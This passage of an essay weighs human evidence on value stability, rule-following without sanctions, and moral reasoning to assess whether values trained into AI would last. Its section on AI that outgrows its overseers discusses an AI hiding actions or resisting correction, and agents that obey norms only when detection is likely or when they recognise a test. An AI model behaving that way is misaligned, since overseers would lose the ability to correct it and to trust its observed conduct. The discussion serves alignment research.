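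Benevolence, the value an AI developer would most want to keep, is less stable among the young. Dutch Millennials' benevolence scores at the start and end of a 12-year period correlated at only 0.25, the lowest of the nine values measured, compared with 0.49 among Baby Boomers. The Millennials' average score rose slightly, but their rankings relative to one another changed a good deal. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* finds that a value is much more stable in people who consider it highly important. A developer could take this as a reason to instill a few values strongly. But people may hold a value strongly because it suits them, in which case instilling it strongly in an AI might not make it stable.

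The averages that researchers usually quote also hide the people who changed most. The median Dutch participant's rankings of the nine values in 2008 and 2020 correlated at 0.70. For a quarter of participants the correlation was below 0.47, and at least one person's ranking had almost reversed. Some of this must be careless answering, but an estimate of how often values last has to include the people whose rankings changed most.

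### Adults who change their minds

A different test comes from sociology. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wanted to know whether adults update their views for good or drift away from a settled opinion and then return to it. They used 183 items from the General Social Survey, which put the same questions to American adults three times over four years. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If each person has a settled view and merely wavers around it, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey's model is:

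predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistently people answer. A φ of 0.5 means settled views, and values closer to 1 mean more updating. Most items had a φ between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 showed no evidence of updating.

One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had only been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low, because the total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance. Even so, fewer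 than 2 percent changed their minds permanently in two years.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that small yearly changes can add up over a lifetime, and that four years is a short time to look for them. It draws on longer panels and on evidence that major life transitions change people's attitudes. Also, if everyone moves in the same direction, the constant α in Kiley and Vaisey's method absorbs the shift, so φ doesn't measure it. Their findings therefore show that adults rarely change position permanently relative to one another, but not how far they all move together.

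Some changes did last. People who switched political party or began going to church tended to stick with it, probably because new friends and habits helped them. Religious activity was among the topics with the most lasting change, and older people changed more than younger people did. In a large Pew Research Center survey from 2023 and 2024, about 35 percent of American adults no longer identified with the religion of their childhood. Many of them must have given up something that had once guided how they lived, though a person can leave a church and still care about the poor.

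The best-known study of lasting change in early adulthood began at Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s. Most of the women there came from well-off, conservative families and had liberal teachers. Before the 1936 presidential election, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that 62 percent of first-year students favored the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 15 percent of those in their last two years. Comparing different classes in one year can't prove that individuals changed, but Newcomb also followed students through college. He and others found the same women again in the 1960s and the 1980s, and most were still more liberal than other women of their age and background. Four years in a new community could override what they had learned at home, and the new views lasted about half a century, helped by the liberal friends and husbands many of them chose.

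Attitudes to same-sex marriage show that older adults can change too. In Gallup's polls, support among Americans rose from 27 percent in 1996 to about 70 percent by the early 2020s, too fast for generational replacement to explain most of the increase. Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting individual change on all six of their questions about gay rights, during years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Support for legal marijuana also grew quickly, but they found only weak individual change on that question, which suggests that much of the growth came from younger people replacing older ones.

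### Continuous learning or getting stuck

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes contrasts the view that people go on learning as adults with the view that they learn habits in childhood and then keep them whatever happens. He thinks continuous learning is the better general account, though he accepts that regional accents, and sometimes phobias, do get stuck.

He compares a long life to shaking a jar. As people move, change jobs and fall in love, they try many ways of thinking and acting, including some that their upbringing had hidden from them or made unappealing. Eventually they settle into whatever suits their inborn rewards. His evidence includes the rapid change in attitudes to gay marriage, though he exaggerates when he says that almost nobody in the United States now opposes it, since roughly three in ten people there still do.

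High correlations in adulthood are consistent with both getting stuck and continuous learning. A continuous learner would look stable after finding habits that suit them, as long as their circumstances and inner rewards stayed much the same. The more useful evidence comes from people whose circumstances changed, and it is mixed. The Bennington students and the converts on same-sex marriage behaved like continuous learners. The adults in the systematic review fit that pattern less clearly, since they mostly kept their rank order through major events.

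On some of Kiley and Vaisey's questions, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, people up to 30 updated their views, but older people showed no sign of doing so. In the German studies, values kept changing until about age 40. These results fit the idea that people's learning slows over several decades, though they can still change when friends, institutions and public opinion all push the same way. Neither of Byrnes's accounts describes this well on its own, because most values settle after childhood, while adults change more slowly than simple continuous learning implies.

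A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that early experience could matter even if people never stop learning. A person might in principle be able to reach any set of values, but changing from one set to another could take longer than a lifetime. If so, people keep some of their early values partly because they don't live long enough to change them, and a system that learned much faster might not keep them.

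The optimists need these studies to explain why values last, not just show that they do. If adults stay kind because their learning has slowed, an AI that keeps learning at full speed may not stay kind. If the reason is that kindness keeps being rewarding, an AI would also have to keep being rewarded for it.

### When a value lasts but its application changes

The most durable values in these studies are also the vaguest. On a questionnaire, people can say that caring for others is important without saying who the others are or what they are owed. Someone might give the same answer at 20 and 60 despite having completely changed their mind about animals, foreigners or gay couples, and the study would record no change in their values.

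Children's sharing seems to become more selective as they grow older. *Developmental Differences in Prosocial Behavior Between Preschool and Late Elementary School* (Flook, Zahn-Waxler and Davidson, 2019) compared 46 preschoolers with 52 children of about ten. The preschoolers shared fairly evenly with different recipients, while the older children gave more to some than to others. Because the two groups were made up of different children, the study can't show directly that anyone changed. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a study of adults with the same limitation. Broad values showed familiar age differences, but the pattern was more complicated and sometimes contradictory when researchers looked at narrower values, such as curiosity and creativity.

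Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom found a much bigger difference in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021). In two experiments with 622 participants, they asked children aged five to nine, and adults, to choose between saving people and saving animals. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one person. Nearly all the adults would save one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. Wilks and her colleagues think people probably learn from those around them to rank humans so far above animals. This study also compared age groups, so some of the difference could be between generations, but it is so large that most children probably change their minds as they grow up.

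Both the children and the adults could truthfully say that they care about others, so an optimist might argue that the value survives and people simply learn to apply it better. That would satisfy someone who wants an AI to share our basic concern for others and improve on our judgment. But an AI could keep that concern and still adopt the children's view of the ten pigs, so the argument would not reassure someone who wants the AI to go on protecting people in particular.

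Whether a change in how people apply a value counts as an improvement also depends on who is judging. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later that view was so rare that researchers dropped the question from the survey. People now generally think American society learned to apply fairness properly, but many Americans in 1972 would have called the change a loss of their values. A developer who had trained an AI to share their view would have recorded the same change in the AI as a failure.

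## Behaviour without sanctions: internalized values or enforcement

Most adults in the long-term studies behave steadily, which fits two hypotheses. The internalization hypothesis is that they follow norms because they value the norms themselves. The enforcement hypothesis is that they follow them because of social enforcement, meaning that other people reward or punish them and their reputation depends on how they behave.

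The hypotheses differ on what happens when sanctions end. A purely prudent person breaks a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the fine for parking by a hydrant is $100 and one offender in ten gets a ticket, this person parks there whenever the convenience is worth more than $10. Once nobody writes tickets, any convenience is enough, so conduct should worsen immediately. People who have internalized the norm should behave roughly as before. Habit makes the results harder to interpret, because someone trained by years of sanctions may keep obeying for a while without caring about the norm, and then slowly stop.

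### Children left alone

Whenever parents leave the room, they test on a small scale whether their child behaves without enforcement. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months of age and distinguished two kinds of compliance. In committed compliance, the child adopts the mother's aim and needs little prompting, for example moving from one pile of toys to the next while tidying up. In situational compliance, the child cooperates only as long as the mother keeps up the pressure.

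The researchers then observed the same children without their mothers. Each mother repeated that the child must not touch the attractive toys on a shelf, gave the child a dull sorting task, then left the room for eight minutes and closed the door. After a minute, a stranger walked in, played with three of the forbidden toys and left. When the children were 33 and 45 months old, their mothers also asked them to finish tidying up alone.

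Children who had shown more committed compliance behaved better when alone, in some cases almost two years later. Of 24 correlations, 12 were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.43. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlations with how children behaved alone, and two negative ones. Committed compliance still predicted how children behaved alone after the researchers controlled for how forcefully each mother used her authority. So two children who look equally obedient in front of their mother may act quite differently after she leaves.

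These effects are moderate and narrow. Willingness to leave the forbidden toys alone was almost unrelated to willingness to tidy up, and each mainly predicted the matching behavior when the child was alone. Even at 45 months, children left alone to tidy up worked at it eagerly only about a quarter of the time. Fearful children were more willing to leave the toys alone but no more willing to tidy up, so some of what looks like an internalized rule may be nervousness about breaking it. A three-year-old may also obey because they expect their mother, who is behind a door, to find out if they don't.

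Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, draw on three long-term studies of about 100 families each and describe children's unsupervised conduct as moderately stable in early childhood. They give guilt a central role. A child who feels bad after misbehaving, or expects to, faces a consequence even if nobody saw. Researchers disagree about where situational compliance (grudging obedience) leads. Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, found that toddlers' committed compliance predicted internalization at preschool age, but their situational compliance did not. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, based on 1,364 children, instead treats situational compliance as an early step toward committed compliance.

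### Explanations, threats and rewards

How parents get children to obey may affect whether the children still obey when unsupervised. Preschoolers gave in during more than 80 percent of the discipline encounters that Hoffman describes in *Empathy and Moral Development*, but he thought that explaining to children how they harmed someone works best in the long run. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* contrasts this method, called induction, with asserting power and withdrawing love.

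In Hoffman's account, when a child makes another child cry, the parent points out that the other child is crying, and why. The child feels some of that distress, realizes he caused it and feels guilty. Later he remembers the lesson but forgets who taught it, so it seems like his own idea. If the parent threatens him instead, he pays attention to the parent and to what will happen to him, and he may mainly learn to check whether the parent is around.

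*Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline* tested this theory with 78 sixth and seventh graders, their mothers and their teachers. Children whose parents relied on explanation rather than power were more empathic, and the more empathic children were more prosocial. But as in other comparisons between families, shared genes or the children's temperaments could explain the link. *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental paths to a hostile mindset* adds that researchers agree far less about mild firmness than about harsh discipline. The effect may also depend on the relationship, since *Children’s representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* attributes the varied results of parental control to how children see their parents.

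Experiments with rewards avoid the problem of shared genes. In Warneken and Tomasello's 2008 study, toddlers received a toy, praise or nothing for helping. After the rewards stopped, those who had received nothing helped 89 percent of the time, those who had been praised 81 percent, and those who had been given toys 53 percent. Katharina Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found a similar effect on three-year-olds' sharing. A reward can apparently replace an existing motive, so that good conduct declines once the rewards end.

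Warneken and Tomasello reported in 2013 that two-year-olds helped about as much whether or not their parents were in the room. But concern for reputation develops soon afterwards. Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) found that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching.

### Games with and without punishment

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) tested the enforcement hypothesis on 240 students in Zurich. They put the students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, worth real money, to keep or put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the contributor 0.6 overall. If everyone gave everything, each member finished with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave. But someone who gave nothing while the other three gave everything finished with 44. The students stayed anonymous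 and had new partners in every round. In half the rounds, they could pay one token to take three away from someone in their group.

In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 tokens, while about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it. In sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped as soon as punishment ended, as the enforcement hypothesis predicts.

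Yet the students may have cared about fairness even though their contributions collapsed. Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would give for each amount others might give. About half gave more when others gave more, and about 30 percent gave nothing regardless. A few free riders can therefore drive down everyone's contributions, because people who would gladly do their share resent making up for those who don't. The students who punished also chose to spend their own money to discipline strangers they would never meet again.

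Punishment doesn't always help. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment with 1,120 people in 16 cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished the generous as well as the selfish, and the chance to punish did much less to increase cooperation. How well enforcement works therefore depends on what the enforcers value.

### Avoiding knowledge of harm

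Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) ran a game in which students could not be punished for their choices and did not need to know whom they were hurting. In the basic version, a student could choose $6 for herself and $1 for an anonymous partner, or $5 for each of them. Fourteen of 19 chose the equal split.

In another version, the student knew what she would get but not what her partner would get. Half the time the payoffs were the same as before, and half the time the partner's payoffs were swapped, so that taking the $6 was best for both of them. She could find out which payoffs applied for free by clicking a button. Fourteen of 32 students didn't click. Among the 16 whose payoffs were the same as in the basic game, only six chose the equal split.

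In a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind, Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) found that 40 percent of participants avoided information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when experimenters provided it. Some of these people may have been inattentive, but many seem to want to avoid feeling selfish more than they want to avoid harming anyone. They hold that value without sanctions, but it is less useful than it first appeared because it gives an agent a reason not to investigate the effects of its actions.

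### Wallets and diplomats

Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) studied this question outside the laboratory. Their assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries, then left. Each transparent wallet held business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13. Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the time when there was no money and 51 percent when there was.

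If people return wallets only because they fear punishment, they should return fewer when there is more cash inside, unless a larger theft seems riskier. The team therefore checked for security cameras, coworkers who might have been watching and laws on lost property, but none of these explained why wallets with more money were reported more often. In the United States, Britain and Poland, they also tried wallets with about $94. Employees there reported 46 percent of wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with $13 and 72 percent of those with $94. They were also more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which was valuable only to its owner, so they apparently cared about the owner as well as about not feeling like thieves.

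A later study in China by Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) found email rates similar to those in Cohn's study, but many more employees kept the wallet safe for its owner than sent an email. Cohn's figures may therefore understate honesty in places where people are more likely to wait for the owner than to write. Even so, employees in Cohn's study failed to report 28 percent of the wallets containing the most money, which would be a high failure rate for a very powerful AI.

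Diplomats at the United Nations in New York offered a longer test, because immunity protected them from parking fines for years. Ray Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) counted about 150,000 unpaid tickets between 1997 and 2002. Kuwait's mission had roughly 250 per diplomat per year, while those of Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. On average, diplomats from more corrupt countries had more unpaid tickets. In late 2002 the city began taking diplomatic plates away from repeat offenders, and the federal government began deducting unpaid fines from foreign aid. Unpaid tickets then fell by about 98 percent.

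The evidence partly supports both hypotheses. Enforcement transformed the behavior of missions that had ignored the rules, but other diplomats had followed them for years without it, although some of their missions may have disciplined their own staff. Parking rules are also a hard case for internalization, since breaking them rarely hurts anyone visibly. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* suggests that people may internalize norms about harm more deeply, either because of an inborn readiness or because children get more experience with them. The mothers Dahl observed insisted more on the child not hurting people than on avoiding mess, which fits the second explanation.

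### When the police disappeared

Serious crime is a harsher test. In September 1944, German forces occupying Denmark arrested the Danish police, and an improvised, mostly ineffective watch replaced them until the following May. According to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenæs, robberies in Copenhagen had already risen to about ten a month in 1943, and they exceeded a hundred a month after the arrests. Thefts reported to insurers increased at least tenfold, but embezzlement and fraud did not rise noticeably. Victims of those two crimes can usually work out who did it, so committing them remained risky even without police.

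So the threat of arrest had been restraining some people, but it was probably not what restrained most people. Even 200 robberies a month, each by a different person, would have meant 1,600 robbers in eight months, or fewer than one in 500 people in a city of about 900,000. Hunger and anger at the occupation may have led some people to rob, while others may have held back because their neighbors were watching.

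Peacetime evidence is less dramatic. Erdwin Pfuhl (1983) examined police strikes in 11 American cities and found no consistent rise in reported crime. But supervisors often kept patrolling during strikes, and victims may not bother to report a burglary when hardly anyone can investigate it.

### Whether power makes people worse

Gaining power over other people is a bigger change than no longer being policed. Historical rulers are poor evidence of what power does, because ruthless people are more likely to seek it. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) assigned power experimentally. Leaders in their games decided how much money they and their followers received, and could enrich themselves in ways that cost the group more than they gained. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom of choice enriched themselves in this way more often. In another with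 240, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This counts against the premise that values persist, though playing for small sums is very different from governing.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found a more encouraging pattern. Power was associated with more selfishness among people who cared little about being moral, and with less among people who cared a lot. If that is right, power mostly lets people act on values they already have. The two studies disagree about how much good character helps.

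Findings on wealth, which also frees people from depending on others, are similarly mixed. Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) reported that upper-class people cheated more, but later attempts to replicate parts of that work failed. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) deliberately misdelivered envelopes containing cash or a bank transfer card to homes in a Dutch city. Rich households returned the envelopes more often than poor ones did. The researchers think this was mainly because the rich households needed the money less.

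### An AI that outgrows its overseers

Pessimists infer from this that once an AI system can hide its actions or resist correction, it resembles a diplomat with immunity, and only the values it has internalized will restrain it. While it is weak, people can retrain it or switch it off, so even a system that cares about nothing people care about has reason to behave. Ordinary human decency offers limited reassurance, because hardly anyone gets the chance to gain enormous power by betraying other people, and we don't know how many would take it.

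Optimists can reply that people are often honest even when nobody can check. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people reported something only they could see, such as a die roll, and earned more for some answers than others. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Optimists might add that very few people behave kindly for 25 years and then turn on their families once they are strong enough.

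But these volunteers had spent their lives in societies that punish dishonesty, and they may have brought the habit of honesty into the laboratory. Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) gave the die task to 2,568 young people in 23 countries and found more dishonesty in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) created such habits within an hour. Some participants first played games with a partner they would probably meet again, which made cooperation profitable. Others played games that usually ended after one round. The first group was then more generous in anonymous games with strangers.

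A habit can be good enough if it lasts, as it seems to have done for the Norwegian diplomats. But nobody has observed such habits lasting a lifetime without enforcement.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a different doubt in 2018. Trained systems often go wrong when they meet inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason why human values should be an exception. If someone discovered that seemingly sentient creatures had evolved in a computer game, for example, gut feeling would be little help in deciding whether it was all right to save the game and never run it again. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to help people might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might also offer them irresistible pleasures or persuade them with wrong moral arguments.

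Other researchers replied that explicit reasoning has worked well in settings very different from those in which humans evolved, and that instinct can stop a person whose grand theory calls for mass killing. Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct can check each other but pointed out that they can also fail together, as he thinks they did in Nazism and cults. His argument is largely speculative, but he identifies a gap in the argument from childhood that better evidence about honesty wouldn't fill. Someone may sincerely hold a value, without thinking of punishment, and still apply it disastrously in circumstances that only great power creates.

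Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that AI training makes the enforcement problem worse. They imagine an AI agent that negotiates by email and must never disclose private messages, but could rescue a stalled deal by forwarding one. If the training process would detect the disclosure, an agent that always keeps secrets and one that keeps them only when it might get caught both forward nothing and earn the same reward. If the disclosure would go undetected, the second agent forwards the message, closes the deal and earns more. Training therefore sometimes favors the second agent and never the first. They conclude that, through reward, an AI can learn a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, which a large enough gain will outweigh.

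People can also come to see a norm as a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those centers and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents, too, can punish their children only for what they notice, yet some of the children in Kochanska's studies left the toys alone even when their mothers couldn't punish them. Guilt or fear may have taken the place of punishment. Baum and colleagues accept that something similar might emerge inside a trained network, and they don't claim that every model obeys only when watched. But they argue that no test of a model's behavior could settle whether it does, since a well-behaved model may have recognized the test.

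Human institutions don't rely on good values alone. They also use audits, contracts, professional reputations and courts to restrain people who lack concern for others. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, points out that the norms and institutions that make it "tolerably safe" to delegate tasks to people do not yet constrain AI systems. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, describes present methods as producing "fragile, shallow alignment" and defines the goal as getting AI to act on human values even when nobody is monitoring it.

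An optimist could see the missing institutions as a practical problem that people can fix, but two proposed fixes would work by extending enforcement. Voudouris and colleagues want to strengthen human supervision so that it stays reliable when AI produces more work than people can check, or work they don't fully understand. For the most important norms, Baum and colleagues would go further and make violations impossible, for instance by denying an agent the means to commit them. Both proposals could make AI much safer, but the argument from childhood was that an AI's values would still guide it after enforcement had stopped working.

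## Studies of moral reasoning: revision or rationalization

An AI that nobody can punish or correct could still change its own values by thinking about them. Amanda Askell raised this possibility in January 2026 in The New York Times' *Can You Teach an A.I. Model to Be Good?* She imagines teaching a six-year-old to be good and then realizing that the child is a genius who, by 15, will be able to "completely destroy" anything incorrect in what she taught.

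Askell leaves open whether good values would survive this. A very clever teenager might decide that morality is made up, but she can also imagine one who is curious, wants to understand ethics, and still cares about being good after thinking it through. On the podcast Offline with Jon Favreau, she again asked what such a child would do at 15. She thinks developers should at least teach models to be good the way we teach people (Valentine, 2026, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*), though she accepts that this may not be enough.

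Research on people supports two accounts of how reasoning affects values. In the first, people revise their values, dropping or changing one when they find a good argument against it. In the second, people rationalize, mostly looking for reasons to keep believing what they already believe. Suppose parents in 1955 taught a boy to be kind, but also that women shouldn't run companies. If he rationalizes, he will keep both values and get better at defending them. If he revises, he may well drop the second, but he could also drop the first. The argument from childhood depends on values persisting, so rationalization would support it, but this would only help developers who got the values right the first time.

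### Kohlberg's stages

The best-known evidence for revision comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who began interviewing boys in Chicago in the 1950s. He told them a story about a man named Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that costs him $200 to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist won't let him pay the rest later, so Heinz steals the drug. Kohlberg cared more about the boys' reasons than about whether they approved of the theft. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the six stages he sorted those reasons into.

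| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorities allow it | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2 | It serves your interests or is a fair trade | He can steal it if he wants his wife to live, and she may return the favor |
| 3 | It comes from good motives | A loving husband would do it |
| 4 | It keeps society in order | He meant well, but there would be chaos if everyone did this |
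| 5 | It respects basic rights and fair procedures | Her right to live matters more than property |
| 6 | Everyone affected could accept it impartially | Even the druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife |

Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1983) reinterviewed boys from the original group every three or four years for 20 years. Of the 51 boys in the main test, none skipped a stage and only three (about 6 percent) showed signs of moving backwards. A chart of the results, Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, shows the first two stages declining sharply in early adolescence. Stage 4 became the most common only in the participants' twenties and thirties, and stage 5 was never common. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6 because he found hardly anyone who reasoned that way consistently.

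Earlier follow-ups had given less tidy results, with some teenagers slipping back and others possibly skipping a stage. Kohlberg responded by rewriting the scoring system and partly redefining the stages. He developed the new system on seven boys and tested it on the other 51, which is much better than testing it on the same seven, but he had still changed his definitions after seeing results that didn't fit them.

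Critics also questioned whether the stages describe everyone's morality. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, pointed out that he had derived them only from interviews with males, and argued that they undervalue an ethic of care. Others thought they favored Western philosophy. According to *The Moral Development of the Child*, John Snarey's review of 45 studies in 27 countries concluded that the sequence could count as universal up to about stage 4. There is little evidence for a natural direction of moral growth past that stage, which a superhuman reasoner would presumably exceed.

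The biggest problem for the argument from childhood is that Kohlberg scored justifications. A boy who condemns the theft at 10 because Heinz will go to jail, and at 25 because society depends on law, has moved up three stages without changing his verdict. He may have revised his values, or he may have found a more impressive defense of the same verdict. The two reasons would lead to different choices if Heinz were sure not to get caught, so the change isn't just verbal. But the study can't show how often people came to care about different things. Scoring justifications can also hide what younger children understand. In experiments from *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, children aged 4 to 11 judged stories where the question "what if everyone did that?" matters. Their judgments followed a pattern similar to adults', although Kohlberg placed explicit arguments of this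 kind at his highest stage.

Reasoning can also get worse by Kohlberg's standards. In *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*, students' scores for principled reasoning rose slightly in the third and fourth years, then fell steadily until the sixth, as they spent more time with patients. Hospitals may teach students to rely on rules and routines, or real patients may make abstract principles less appealing.

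Moving up the stages seems to depend on argument with other people. When Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt led 12 weekly debates with sixth graders, more than half of them rose a full stage. Later attempts usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less. In an earlier experiment, children who only listened to adults' moral judgments changed very little. In another experiment that Crain describes, adolescents preferred the most advanced argument they heard, even when they didn't fully understand it. That preference could help people improve their values, but someone with a sophisticated bad argument might also use it to mislead them.

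### When the reasons run out

Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that Kohlberg had studied the wrong part of the mind. In his view, a moral judgment usually arrives as a quick intuition, and reasoning follows, more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge looking for the truth. He thought other people's reasons can change our minds by giving us a new intuition, for instance by describing how an act looks to its victim, but that people seldom argue themselves out of a moral judgment in private.

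Haidt's most famous evidence was a study with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. An interviewer discussed several stories with 30 students and challenged whatever they said. In one story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret, and it brings them closer. Students who condemned them often mentioned the risk of birth defects or emotional harm, and the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many students admitted that they couldn't explain their verdict but held it anyway, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

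If he is right, winning every argument with Askell's 15-year-old wouldn't change her values, because they were never based on the arguments. The same would be true if her parents had taught her to despise another race.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) replied that the students may have had good reasons. Most of the people they tested didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that breaking a strong social norm is wrong in itself, which is also a reason. After the researchers accounted for these people, hardly anyone remained who condemned the siblings without a reason. This weakens the claim that moral judgments don't depend on reasons, though it may accept the participants' reasons too readily. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) found that people who cited harm in this case often didn't apply the same principle consistently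 to other cases, such as contact sports, so some of the reasons were probably excuses.

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) used the same story to test whether a good argument can change a verdict. Some participants read a strong argument for the siblings, which said that disgust at incest evolved to prevent unhealthy offspring and so is no guide when there can't be any. Others read a weak argument that more lovemaking means more love in the world. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only if they had to think for a couple of minutes before answering. This is what we should expect if people were revising their views, since rationalizers would have no particular reason to be moved by the better argument.

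In another experiment in the same paper, participants who solved puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer before judging moral dilemmas were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. This result has replicated poorly. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, records two failed attempts to reproduce the paper's findings. The experiment with the strong and weak arguments is more relevant to revision, but it is a single result from one unusual story, so it can't support much.

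Other research suggests that reflection changes moral judgments, but not always in the same direction. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, found that Americans who did well on such puzzles were more selective about what they treated as a moral matter. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes experiments in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change how much they weighed consequences. Paxton's puzzle experiment seemed to show the opposite. These studies give developers little hope of predicting where an AI's values are heading, because reflection does not seem to lead people reliably to the same moral views.

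### Numeracy and political bias

Someone with greater ability might also be better at protecting a mistaken belief. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw invented results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Most people notice that 223 is the largest number and decide that the cream works. But 75 percent of those who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. People who scored well on a test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, were more likely to get this right.

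Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime in place of rashes. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of them, so that the correct answer fitted liberal views in one version and conservative views in the other. Among less numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics it contradicted. Among highly numerate people, the gap was about 45 points. The likely explanation is that people who liked the obvious answer stopped there, while people who disliked it looked again, which helped only those who could do the sums.

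The extra bias among numerate people, which would be bad news for anyone who expects intelligence to correct an AI's mistakes, has proved hard to reproduce. Kahan and Peters reported a successful replication in 2017, after another team had failed. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) found at most a much weaker effect in a preregistered replication, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Some of the original gap may also have been reasonable caution, since a person with good grounds to think that gun bans reduce crime *should* check more carefully when a table appears to show that they don't.

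So people do seem to check unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, but it is doubtful that the smartest people do it most. The experiment also concerned beliefs about what a policy does. Someone could be biased about handgun statistics without any change in their values, so even a solid result would have been only indirect evidence of how reasoning affects values.

### Ethics classes and ethics professors

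In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to learn about the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group (UC Riverside, 2020).

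The researchers also obtained campus dining receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of purchases costing at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell by about one-seventh, to 45 percent, in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. Schwitzgebel reports in *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021) that counting purchases differently gives a smaller drop, from 28 to 25 percent.

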